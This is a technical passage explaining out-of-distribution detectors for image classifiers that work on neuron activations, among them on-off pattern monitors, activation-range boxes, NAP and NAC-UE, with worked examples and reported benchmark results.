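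Kim and colleagues also reject the replacement, partly because adding tests can lower its value. If two test inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set exercises the neuron at least as thoroughly. They also argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only unusual cases can expose many faults while leaving most of the network's ordinary behaviour untested.

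The third premise matters less for OOD detection than for testing, because any label is wrong for an OOD image, whatever state the neurons are in. It does matter for ID images, where a warning is useful only if the classifier's answer is less reliable than usual. The testing studies don't show whether it is, because they score whole test sets rather than individual images. An early activation monitor provides more direct evidence.

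### Storing on-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the patterns of a ReLU layer close to the output. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the finished network, and keep the images that it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these, write 1 for every monitored neuron with a positive activation and 0 for every other neuron. Activations of 1.3, 0, 0.2 and 0 give the pattern 1010.
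3. Add the pattern to the set for the image's class.
4. Enlarge each set with all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance.
5. For a new image, let the network predict a class, and give a warning if the image's pattern is not in that class's set.

The fourth step can produce very large sets. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored pattern adds 40 others at distance one and 780 at distance two. The monitor therefore stores the set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that checks the bits in a fixed order and ends in "stored" or "not stored". Patterns that share a continuation share that part of the graph, and a bit that makes no difference needs no check. For example, the set of all four-bit patterns that begin with 1 and end with 0 requires checking only the first and last bits. Looking up a pattern takes at most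 one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

BDDs become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class, measured by how much the class's logit changes with the neuron's activation. In the penultimate layer, this is the weight connecting the neuron to the logit.

They tested the monitor on two small networks, one for MNIST digits and one for German traffic signs. On the traffic signs, they monitored only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

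| Network | Differing bits allowed (γ) | Images with unseen patterns | Misclassified images among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

When the monitor allowed no differing bits, about 33% of the traffic-sign images produced unseen patterns, although the network misclassified only 3.27% of its validation images. The training images did not produce all the patterns that ordinary images do, even with only 21 neurons. The two percentages probably refer to different sets of images, since the error rate covers all 43 types of sign and the monitor covered one. If they referred to the same images, the misclassified images with unseen patterns would make up 0.3292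 × 0.1013 = 3.33% of the total, which is more than the overall error rate of 3.27%.

The results support the third premise for individual images. On MNIST, the network misclassified 10.70% of the images with unseen patterns, compared with 1.19% of all images. But an unseen pattern alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because the network classified about nine in ten of these images correctly.

Allowing some bits to differ greatly reduced false alarms on the traffic signs. As γ rose from 0 to 3, false alarms on correctly classified images fell from 29.6% of all images to 2.1%, while warnings about misclassified images fell only from 3.3% to 2.5% (calculated by multiplying the last two columns). On MNIST, a higher γ meant missing many more of the network's errors. The monitor caught about 69% of them with γ = 0 but only 16% with γ = 2.

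Cheng and colleagues choose γ by increasing it until warnings on validation images often coincide with mistakes. The table's figures also come from validation images, so they may be somewhat optimistic. Since all the images show known classes, the experiment does not directly test how well the monitor detects new classes.

### Storing each neuron's range

On-off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores the minimum and maximum activation of each neuron for each class, again using only correctly classified training images. The ranges for a class form a rectangle if there are two neurons and a higher-dimensional box if there are more. The monitor accepts a prediction if every neuron's activation lies within its range for the predicted class.

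In one example, a class has five training vectors: (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The ranges are 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts the activations (0.03, 0.35) but rejects (0.10, 0.35).

A box always contains the activation vectors of the training images used to build it, so the monitor never warns about those images. More training data can enlarge the box but never shrink it, so one unusual image can permanently widen a neuron's range, even if no other image comes near the new limit. An activation vector outside the box differs from all the vectors used to build it in at least one neuron, but a vector inside may still come from a new class. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detector in parallel to catch such cases.

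In a ReLU layer, a neuron that was off for at least one training image has a lower limit of zero, and no later activation can fall below it. For that neuron, the monitor can only detect activations that are too large. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a testing measure, strong neuron activation coverage, that likewise counts only the neurons that exceed their upper limit.

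Monitoring more neurons also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and each has a 0.01% chance of falling outside its range on an ID image. If the neurons were independent, about 5% of ID images would put at least one neuron outside its range and cause a false alarm. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a variant that avoids some false alarms by tolerating a fixed number of violations. It sets each neuron's range to a certain number of standard deviations around its mean, so a single extreme training image has less effect on the limits.

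### What bits and ranges leave out

A layer of four neurons can show where the two kinds of record fail. Suppose four training images of one class produce the activations (2, 0, 1, 0), (3, 0, 0.5, 0), (0, 1.5, 0, 2) and (0, 2.5, 0, 1). The first two have the pattern 1010, and the last two have the pattern 0101. The ranges of the four neurons are 0 to 3, 0 to 2.5, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. Also suppose the network assigns four new inputs to this class.

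| New input | Activations | Pattern | Bits that differ from nearest stored pattern | Within all four ranges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 0, 0.8, 0) | 1010 | 0 | No |
| Q | (2.5, 2, 0.8, 1.5) | 1111 | 2 | Yes |
| R | (2.5, 0.01, 0.8, 0) | 1110 | 1 | Yes |
| S | (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) | 1010 | 0 | Yes |

P activates the first neuron three times as strongly as any training image did, but the pattern monitor accepts it because the bits record only that the neuron is on. Q turns on all four neurons at once, a combination no training image produced. The range monitor accepts Q because each activation is within its training range. The pattern monitor rejects Q unless it allows two differing bits.

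R shows a disadvantage of bits. Its activations are close to those of a normal image, but its pattern is new because its second neuron is barely on. S activates two neurons, both very weakly. Both monitors accept it, although every training image activated at least one neuron twenty times as strongly.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the problem with Q by grouping each class's training vectors into clusters and drawing a separate box around each cluster. In the example, one box would hold the first two training vectors and another the last two. Q and S would fall outside both boxes. R would also fall outside, because the second neuron is always off in the first cluster, but extending each range by 0.05 would include it again.

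Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, show how much empty space clustering can remove. In one example, a single box around five points spans 0.1 to 1.0 in one dimension and 0.2 to 1.0 in the other, an area of 0.72. Grouping the points into two clusters and drawing a box around each reduces the total area to 0.09. Smaller boxes reject more unfamiliar inputs but leave less room for normal variation.

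Wu and colleagues also build boxes from training images that the network misclassifies. If a new input falls in both a box of correct decisions and a box of incorrect ones, their monitor returns "uncertain". Many such overlaps would suggest that the layer doesn't separate correct decisions from incorrect ones, so better ranges would be unlikely to help.

### Allowing for small changes to the input

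Input R is a small example of a problem that *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports from a laboratory race track. Slight changes in lighting caused false alarms when nothing unusual was happening. Adding validation data to the record did not solve the problem, because the validation set could not contain every small variation either.

Cheng's solution is to compute, for each training image, a lower and an upper bound on each monitored neuron's activation when every pixel, or every activation in an earlier layer, can change by up to Δ. A range monitor stores these bounds in place of the single activation. A pattern monitor stores 1 if the neuron is on throughout the interval and 0 if it is off throughout. If the neuron could be either, the monitor stores "don't care" and accepts both values.

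Suppose a neuron has weights 1.5 and −1.0 and a bias of 0.1. The inputs 0.2 and 0.5 give a sum of −0.1, so the neuron is off. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the sum can change by up to 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, so it lies between −0.35 and 0.15. The neuron could turn on, so its bit becomes "don't care". For the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, the sum lies between 1.0 and 1.5, so the bit remains 1.

This guarantees that the monitor will not give a warning if a new input is within Δ of a training input in every pixel, or in every activation of the chosen earlier layer. The monitor may still miss unfamiliar inputs, and intervals that are too wide could make it accept almost anything.

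In the laboratory, the vehicle's network produced waypoints from camera images, so it was not a classifier. The robust monitor lowered the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. It detected unusual conditions, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, about as often as before. Cheng also found monitors that gave no false alarms but rarely gave any warnings.

The method also works with more than one bit per neuron. Two bits can distinguish four intervals, from 00 for the lowest activations through 01 and 10 to 11 for the highest. A pattern monitor could then detect that the first neuron of input P is unusually active. However, the number of differing bits no longer corresponds to how far an activation has moved. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one, despite the interval between them.

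### Nearest patterns in several layers

BDDs limit a monitor to a few hundred neurons at most, but modern image networks have hundreds of channels in each of many layers. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) avoid this limit by storing the patterns as plain arrays of bits and comparing each new pattern with all of them on a graphics processor. Their detector, NAP (neuron activation patterns), also replaces the yes-or-no lookup with a distance from the stored patterns.

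Most of the patterns come from convolutional layers. Each channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its output is a grid of activations. A layer with 512 channels and a 28 × 28 grid has more than 400,000 activations. NAP reduces each grid to its maximum or its average, which leaves 512 numbers. The maximum usually worked better.

The next step turns these numbers into bits. Zero would be a poor threshold, because the maximum of a whole grid is often positive. NAP instead sets the smallest p percent of the numbers to 0 and the remaining positive ones to 1. Suppose eight channels have the values

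0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0.9, 2.2, 0.1, 0.5.

With p = 50, the four smallest values become 0, which gives the pattern 01011100. With p = 75, only 3.1 and 2.2 remain, and the pattern is 01000100. Doubling all eight values would not change either pattern. A bit therefore records whether a channel is among the strongest for this image, not whether it is on. (One formula in the paper appears to take the percentile for each channel over a dataset instead, but Olber and colleagues' conference slides describe the version above.)

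At test time, NAP finds the stored training pattern that differs from the new one in the fewest bits. If the stored patterns are 01011100 and 11000110 and the new one is 01011001, the distances are 2 and 6, so the layer's distance is 2. According to the slides, NAP keeps a separate store for each combination of layer and class, and searches the one for the predicted class. In the paper's formula, the search covers all of a layer's training patterns, regardless of class.

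NAP is close to the KNN detector with k = 1, except that it compares bits instead of feature vectors. For 50,000 training images and 512 channels, the bits take up 3.2 megabytes per layer, compared with 102 megabytes for 32-bit numbers. But a single odd training image can easily cause either detector to make mistakes.

In a supplement to the paper, Olber and colleagues defend the use of bits by noting that an image does not change a ReLU neuron's incoming weights if the neuron is off for that image. An on-off pattern therefore shows which neurons an image could have helped to train. This argument doesn't show that the strength of the active neurons is unimportant. It also fits the percentile version poorly, since an image can help train a channel that is on but still gets a 0 because other channels are stronger.

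NAP gives each layer its own distance threshold, chosen using OOD validation images, and combines the layers in one of two ways. The first method rescales the distances and thresholds, subtracts each threshold from its distance and adds up the differences. The second takes a majority vote based on whether each layer's distance exceeds its threshold. Suppose three layers have rescaled distances of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.28 and thresholds of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. The differences are 0.05, −0.10 and 0.03, which add up to −0.02, so the first method narrowly classifies the input as ID. Two of the three distances exceed their thresholds, so the second method classifies it as OOD.

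Olber and colleagues tested NAP on the standard image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in 308 experiments. Each experiment used one dataset as ID, a second as OOD data for tuning and a third as OOD data for testing. The datasets included MNIST, FashionMNIST (greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives average AUROC for the better-scoring version of NAP and two of its strongest competitors. One competitor, ODIN, is a softmax detector that raises the temperature and slightly alters the image to increase its top probability.

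| ID dataset | NAP, VGG | Mahalanobis, VGG | ODIN, VGG | NAP, ResNet | Mahalanobis, ResNet | ODIN, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 99.99% | 98.08% | 99.96% | 99.59% | 92.47% |
| FashionMNIST | 98.36% | 98.63% | 88.83% | 98.74% | 98.05% | 83.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.59% | 88.72% | 91.52% | 83.55% | 84.85% | 92.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.20% | 68.16% | 78.41% | 66.14% | 65.37% | 75.97% |
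| STL-10 | 95.20% | 91.04% | 89.13% | 80.53% | 75.79% | 88.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.89% | 84.34% | 74.94% | 83.28% | 81.75% | 83.16% |
| All experiments | 91.37% | 88.36% | 86.50% | 85.67% | 84.59% | 85.61% |

NAP had the highest overall average on both networks. On VGG, it led the Mahalanobis detector by three points. On ResNet, it led ODIN by only 0.06 points, and that lead depended heavily on the two simplest datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, where ODIN was far behind. ODIN was 8 to 10 points ahead on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The averages mix OOD sets that resemble the ID data with others that look completely different, so they are not comparable with OpenOOD results.

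The results support a weaker form of the second premise. OOD images usually lie farther from the stored patterns than ID images do, though many don't stand out clearly. NAP was also fairly fast, at 8 milliseconds per image on VGG and 15 on ResNet. The Mahalanobis detector took 217 and 86 milliseconds in the same tests, and the energy score took 3 and 8.

The main difficulty is choosing the settings. Olber and colleagues found no layer that worked best in every case, so they search over layers, percentiles and pooling methods for each network and dataset. A setting tuned on one kind of OOD image can also do worse on another. In one layer of a VGG network trained on FashionMNIST, p = 30 separated ID images from MNIST digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%, while p = 90 gave 64% on the digits and 79% on the noise.

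## Neuron activation coverage as a density score

Stored patterns and ranges record whether training data ever produced a state but not how often, so a state produced by one odd image counts the same as one produced by half the training set. Neuron activation coverage (NAC) replaces this yes-or-no record with a histogram for each neuron, so a state's score depends on how many training images produced similar states. Liu and colleagues also redefine a neuron's state as its activation multiplied by its influence on the classifier's output, so the same activation can give a common state in one image and a rare state in another.

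### Activation times influence

Write a for a neuron's activation and g for its influence. The NAC state is

s = σ(α · a · g), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The constant α is the steepness, which sets how quickly s approaches 0 or 1 as the product a · g moves away from zero.

The influence g is a gradient, the rate at which some quantity changes when the activation rises slightly. Here the quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a uniform vector, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C, and the softmax probabilities:

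D = (1/C) · [log(1/(C·p₁)) + … + log(1/(C·p_C))].

D is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and positive otherwise. To find its gradient, replace each log pᵢ with zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)), which follows from the softmax formula. This gives

D = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) − (z₁ + … + z_C)/C − log C.

The first term is the energy score. When the logit zᵢ rises slightly, this term rises at the rate pᵢ, the average logit rises at the rate 1/C, and log C stays the same. Therefore

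∂D/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1/C.

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the three gradients are 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24.

A neuron in the penultimate layer affects D only through the logits. If w_c is the weight that connects it to class c, its influence is

g = w₁(p₁ − 1/C) + … + w_C(p_C − 1/C).

This is the neuron's average weight under the predicted probabilities, minus its plain average weight over all classes. It is positive if the neuron's weights tend to be larger for classes with higher predicted probability, and negative if they tend to be smaller.

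Suppose a neuron responds to wheels, with weights of −0.6 for cat, −0.3 for dog and 0.9 for truck. Its activation is 2 in each of the following four images, and α is 1.

| Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Influence g | Product a · g | State s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.765 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.51 | −1.02 | 0.27 |

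A histogram of raw activations would not distinguish between the four images. The NAC state separates the first image, in which the wheel neuron supports the answer "truck", from the last, in which the neuron is just as active but the classifier answers "cat". Training data would probably contain many images like the first and few like the last.

Liu and colleagues describe the state as an "input times gradient" explanation combined with the model's confidence. Multiplying a value by its gradient is a common way to estimate how much that value contributed to a network's output.

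For a neuron in an earlier layer, g comes from backpropagation, which multiplies the rates of change along each path to the output and adds the products. A ReLU neuron that is off has a rate of change of zero, so paths through it add nothing. Suppose an earlier neuron feeds the wheel neuron with a weight of 0.5 and another neuron, currently off, with a weight of 2. In the first image, the earlier neuron's g is 0.5 × 0.765 = 0.38, with nothing added by the path through the neuron that is off, despite its larger weight.

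### Why the gradient carries the model's confidence

The factor pᵢ − 1/C is zero for every class when the softmax is uniform, and it moves away from zero as the classifier becomes more confident. By contrast, treating the predicted class as the correct label gives the usual training loss a gradient of p − 1 for that class, which shrinks to zero as confidence approaches 100%.

The divergence D is a worse measure of confidence than its gradient. In the energy example, input A had logits of 9, 7 and 4 and a top probability of 0.88, while input C had logits of 8, 8 and 1 and was split evenly between cat and dog. D is 1.37 for A but 1.93 for C, because D grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, and truck's probability is nearly zero for C. The gradients are 0.54, −0.21 and −0.33 for A, and 0.17, 0.17 and −0.33 for C. Their absolute values sum to 1.08 for A and 0.67 for C,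 which ranks A as more confident than C, as expected.

Liu and colleagues took this gradient from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which introduced the GradNorm detector. GradNorm computes the gradient of the same divergence with respect to the network's weights and uses its overall size as a familiarity score, on the working hypothesis that ID images produce larger gradients than OOD images. The paper reported that this worked better than using the divergence directly.

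*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes the reason OOD data have smaller gradients as "still unclear". The paper studies shifted data from classes the classifier was trained on, computes gradients from the standard training loss with generated labels, and finds that the shifted data have larger gradients. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the loss and on the kind of shift.

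NAC's histograms record which products the training data usually produced, so unusually large and unusually small products can both receive a low score. The method therefore works without assuming that out-of-distribution inputs shift the product in a particular direction.

### From counts to coverage

Liu and colleagues define coverage using the probability density κ(s), which describes how densely the training states fill the region around s. A constant r sets the density at which coverage reaches its maximum:

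Φ(s) = min(κ(s), r) / r.

In practice they estimate the density with a histogram. If n training images produce O states in a bin of width h, the density there is about O/(n·h). Setting r = O\*/(n·h), where O\* is the required count, makes n and h cancel:

Φ(s) = min(O/O\*, 1).

For example, with one neuron, 1,000 training images, five bins of equal width and a required count of 50, r is 50/(1,000 × 0.2) = 0.25.

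| State | Training images in the bin | Estimated density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 300 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 600 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap stops one very common state from making up for several unseen ones. Without it, the bin with 600 images would score 600/50 = 12 and the bin with 80 would score 1.6. An input with one neuron in the 600-image bin and three in empty bins would average 3, and would seem more familiar than an input with all four neurons in 80-image bins, which would average 1.6. With the cap, the averages are 0.25 and 1.

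The required count O\* determines how much coverage depends on how often a state occurred. With O\* = 1, a bin gets full coverage once a single image has reached it. This is close to the range monitor, except that gaps inside the range still count as unseen. With O\* = 600, the coverages in the table become 0.03, 0.5, 1, 0.13 and 0, which are proportional to the density. The detector would then penalise an ordinary image for being in a less common part of the distribution.

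NAC-UE, the detector built on this function (UE stands for uncertainty estimation), works as follows:

1. Run the chosen training images through the finished classifier.
2. For each image, backpropagate D to the chosen layers and compute the state of every neuron.
3. Count the states in each bin, with a separate histogram for each neuron.
4. For a new image, compute the states in the same way and look up their coverage.
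5. Average the coverage over the neurons in each layer, then add up the layer averages. Accept the image as ID if the sum reaches the threshold.

If four neurons have coverages of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, their layer scores the average, 0.6. If a second layer scores 0.95, the total is 1.55 out of a possible 2. Averaging within each layer first keeps a layer with 2,048 neurons from outweighing one with 256.

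Averaging also makes NAC-UE insensitive to a single unusual neuron. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, moving one from a full bin to an empty one lowers the layer's score by only 0.0005, so the score falls noticeably only when many neurons shift together. A range monitor would flag the single neuron at once, but it would also raise more false alarms.

PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nac* is an independent implementation, labeled as AI-coded in its documentation. For a convolutional layer, it multiplies activation and gradient at each position of a channel's grid and averages the products, so each channel contributes one state per image.

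Because the histograms pool all classes, a few hundred or a thousand images are enough to fill them, even for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The early activation monitors kept a separate record for each predicted class. The prediction still affects the state through g, as the wheel neuron shows, but a state common only in truck images also counts as familiar when the classifier predicts another class.

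### Choosing the steepness

The products a · g are often close to zero, so the steepness α has to match their scale. The table gives the states for five products at three values of α.

| Product a · g | α = 1 | α = 100 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.495 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| −0.005 | 0.499 | 0.378 | 0.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.953 | 1.000 |

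At α = 10,000, the sigmoid is so steep that every state is practically 0 or 1, so the histogram records only the sign of the product. If at least O\* training images produced each sign, all five products get full coverage, and so would a product of 3 or 300. With 50 bins of equal width, α = 1 has much the same effect, because the five states fall into the two bins on either side of 0.5. At α = 100, they fall into five different bins.

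The published version of NAC uses bins on a logarithmic scale. PyTorch-OOD makes its bins narrowest near 0 and 1 and widest around 0.5. For small s, the logarithm of s is close to α · a · g, so these bins largely undo the sigmoid's compression. With 50 bins, they divide values of α · a · g between about 0.9 and 13 in magnitude into fairly even steps, merge values closer to zero into two bins and put everything beyond 13 into the outermost bins. A larger steepness α therefore lets the bins distinguish smaller products a · g. At α = 100, they distinguish products between about 0.009 and 0.13 in magnitude, and at α = 1,000, products a tenth as large.

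With unequal bins, a count divided by O\* no longer corresponds to one fixed density, since a wide bin collects O\* images more easily than a narrow one. Coverage still records how many images came near a state, but how close counts as "near" depends on the width of the bin.

Liu and colleagues tested different values of the steepness on CIFAR-10, using only the last of a ResNet-18's four blocks of convolutional layers. With the same classifier and images, the average AUROC on the far-OOD sets ranged from 54.69%, which is barely above chance, to 93.21%.

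### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues tested whether the influence weighting matters by splitting the state into three factors: the activation, the gradient of the logits with respect to it, and the deviation of the softmax probabilities from uniform. They tested each combination on ImageNet with the last block of a ResNet-50.

| Factors in the state | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 89.42% | 45.70% |
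| Gradient of the logits | 64.13% | 84.20% |
| Deviation from uniform | 80.96% | 59.39% |
| Activation and gradient of the logits | 88.9% | 43.43% |
| Gradient of the logits and deviation from uniform | 87.85% | 49.29% |
| Activation and deviation from uniform | 89.47% | 44.71% |
| All three | 94.57% | 26.89% |

Raw activations alone do fairly well, which supports the basic idea of recording how often training data produced a state. Using the full state raises AUROC by about five points and reduces the number of OOD images accepted by two-fifths. Combining the activation with the gradient of the logits gives a slightly lower AUROC than the activation alone, although Liu and colleagues cite this pair as an example of how combining factors improves on using one.

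The gain is large only when all three factors are present. This is probably because the gradient of the logits describes the neuron's effect on every class, while the deviation from uniform picks out the classes the network is currently predicting. Without the deviation, the wheel neuron would have the same weights whether the network predicted "cat" or "truck". If the gradient were removed instead, the state would still contain the confidence but not which classes the neuron supports.

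The choice of blocks matters far more for some classifiers than for others.

| ID dataset and network | Last block only | All four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.21% | 94.60% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.37% | 86.98% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.57% | 95.3% |

Measured by average AUROC on far-OOD sets, the last block alone is close to useless on CIFAR-100, and adding the other three blocks raises the score by more than 28 points. On ImageNet, adding them raises the score by less than one point.

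Lower classifier accuracy can't fully explain the poor result on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that neurons behave less stably in a less accurate classifier, and their CIFAR-100 classifier is right about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10. But the ImageNet classifier's accuracy is only 76%, and its last block detects OOD images well on its own.

Early layers carry more information about an image's style, so some of the gain may come from recognising appearance. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, NAC-UE using four blocks has an AUROC of 93% on the handwritten digits of MNIST but only 73% on the photographs of Places365. Digits differ from CIFAR photographs from the first layer on, while photographs of scenes have similar edges and colours.

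Adding up the blocks' scores gives each block the same weight. Liu and colleagues also tried weights between 0.2 and 1, chosen on validation data. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR95 from 18.31% to 15.84%. They say that larger weights on deeper blocks often worked better, but their best combination only partly fits this. The weights from the last block to the first were 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, so the last block had the same weight as the first.

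The first version of the paper, from 2023, reports much better results than the published one. It gives an AUROC of 99.99% and an FPR95 of 0.03% on ImageNet using only the last block of a ResNet-50, while the published version gives 94.57% and 26.89% for that block. The test sets partly differ, but both versions include iNaturalist and Textures. On iNaturalist, the AUROC fell from 100% to 96.52%, even though the later detector used four blocks.

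The first version used 10,000 bins or more, and its results were very sensitive to this number. For a larger ResNet, the AUROC was 94.33% with 5,000 bins and 99.88% with 10,000. The published version searches over settings of up to 1,000 bins and often selects 50. The earlier results still appear in discussions of NAC, but the published ones, which follow the OpenOOD protocol, are a better guide.

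### Three settings for each block

Each block has its own number of bins M, steepness α and required count O\*. Liu and colleagues chose the following values for their ResNets, listed as M / α / O\*.

| Block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 50 / 100 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 3,000 / 10 |
| 3 | 500 / 1,000 / 100 | 1,000 / 10 / 500 | 50 / 300 / 500 |
| 2 | 50 / 0.001 / 5 | 50 / 1 / 500 | 500 / 0.01 / 50 |
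| 1 (first) | 500 / 0.001 / 100 | 50 / 0.005 / 5 | 1,000 / 1 / 5,000 |

The values follow no obvious pattern across datasets. In block 3, for example, the best steepness is 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for CIFAR-100, although the networks have the same design and the images come from the same larger collection.

Some settings also change what the histogram does. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues build the ResNet-50 histograms from 1,000 training images, but each bin in the first block needs 5,000 images for full coverage. If each image contributes one state per channel, no bin in that block can be full. Coverage there is the count divided by 5,000, so the block can add at most 0.2 to the total, and the required count acts as a hidden weight on the block.

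The smallest steepness values are odd in another way. With PyTorch-OOD's 50 bins and α = 0.001, a product must exceed about 870 to leave the two middle bins. Unless products in the second block are that large, the histogram records little more than their sign. Liu and colleagues may have spaced their bins differently, but the example shows why the three settings can't be judged separately.

The search covers three values of M, six of O\* and five or six of α, which gives roughly 100 combinations per block. Four blocks together have about 100 million combinations, so the only practical options are to sample them or tune one block at a time.

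The search uses OpenOOD's ID and OOD validation images, and the OOD ones come from the same collections as some of the test images. A method with twelve settings can adapt more to such images than one with a single threshold or none. The drop from 93.21% to 54.69% suggests how much performance could suffer if an engineer had no suitable OOD images for choosing α, though the lower figure comes from the worst value in a sweep.

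### Data and running time

NAC needs few training images. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 for each CIFAR classifier (about 2% of the training set), 1,000 for the ImageNet ResNet-50 (less than 0.1%), and 50,000 for an ImageNet transformer. They also tested random subsets of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, drawing each size five times, and 1% of the training data worked about as well as all of it.

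This makes sense for one-dimensional histograms. With 50 bins, 1,000 images give an average of 20 per bin, and most neurons' states are concentrated in a few bins. A joint histogram of two neurons would need 2,500 bins, and one of ten neurons would need about 10¹⁷.

Preparation is also quick because the sample is small. The table gives times for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 on one graphics card. GEN is a detector that uses only the softmax probabilities.

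| Detector | Preparation | Total test time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0 s | 43.33 s | 89.76% |
| ViM | 1,087.82 s | 48.10 s | 92.68% |
| NAC-UE, last block | 5.43 s | 39.63 s | 94.57% |
| NAC-UE, last two blocks | 6.75 s | 46.09 s | 95.05% |
| NAC-UE, last three blocks | 7.75 s | 69.73 s | 95.23% |

NAC-UE with one block appears faster than GEN, probably because of differences in implementation or measurement, since both need a full pass through the network and NAC-UE must also compute gradients and look up 2,048 states. Comparing NAC-UE with one block and with three is more informative because the detector is the same. Using three blocks increases test time by 76%, since backpropagation has to reach further into the network, and raises the AUROC by 0.66 points.

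NAC-UE uses backpropagation, so a deployed system has to keep intermediate activations in memory and be able to compute gradients while classifying images, which MSP, energy and KNN don't require. Software that runs trained networks often discards these activations as soon as it can.

### Two neurons that always fire together

Like separate ranges, separate histograms don't record which states occur together. Suppose two neurons are both off in 500 training images and both on in the other 500. With raw activations and a required count of 50, each neuron has full coverage for both "off" and "on". A new input that turns on only the first neuron then gets the highest possible score, a coverage of 1 for both neurons, although no training image produced that combination.

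A detector that stores on-off patterns would not find the pattern 10 in a record containing only 00 and 11. The Mahalanobis distance would also be large, because the two activations are almost perfectly correlated in training. NLC also uses covariances, although Kim and colleagues argue that it could use them more fully.

NAC's influence weighting may partly compensate for this. The factor g depends on the softmax probabilities, which depend on every neuron in the layer. If the second neuron is unexpectedly off, the probabilities can change, and the first neuron's state changes with them.

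In an example classifier with two classes, A and B, each neuron has a weight of 1 for class A and 0 for class B, and an activation of 2 when it is on. The logits are z_A = a₁ + a₂ and z_B = b, where b is a constant bias. The influence of either neuron is p_A − 0.5, and the table shows the resulting product for the first neuron.

| Bias b | Both neurons on (seen in training) | First neuron on alone | Does the new product match a training state? |
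|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.462 | No |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0 | Yes, it equals the product when the neuron is off |
| −10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes, it equals the product when both are on |

With b = 1, the probability of class A falls from 0.95 to 0.73 when the second neuron is off. The first neuron's product is halved and can land in an empty bin. The second neuron's product is 0, and it still has full coverage. If the first product does land in an empty bin, the pair's average coverage drops from 1 to 0.5.

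With b = 2, the missing neuron leaves the two classes exactly tied. Both neurons then have zero influence, so both states are 0.5, as they are when both neurons are off. Because of the weighting, even a detector that could otherwise measure how strongly the first neuron fired misses this anomaly.

With b = −10, class A has a probability of almost 100% whatever values the two neurons take. The influence barely changes, and the new combination again gets full coverage.

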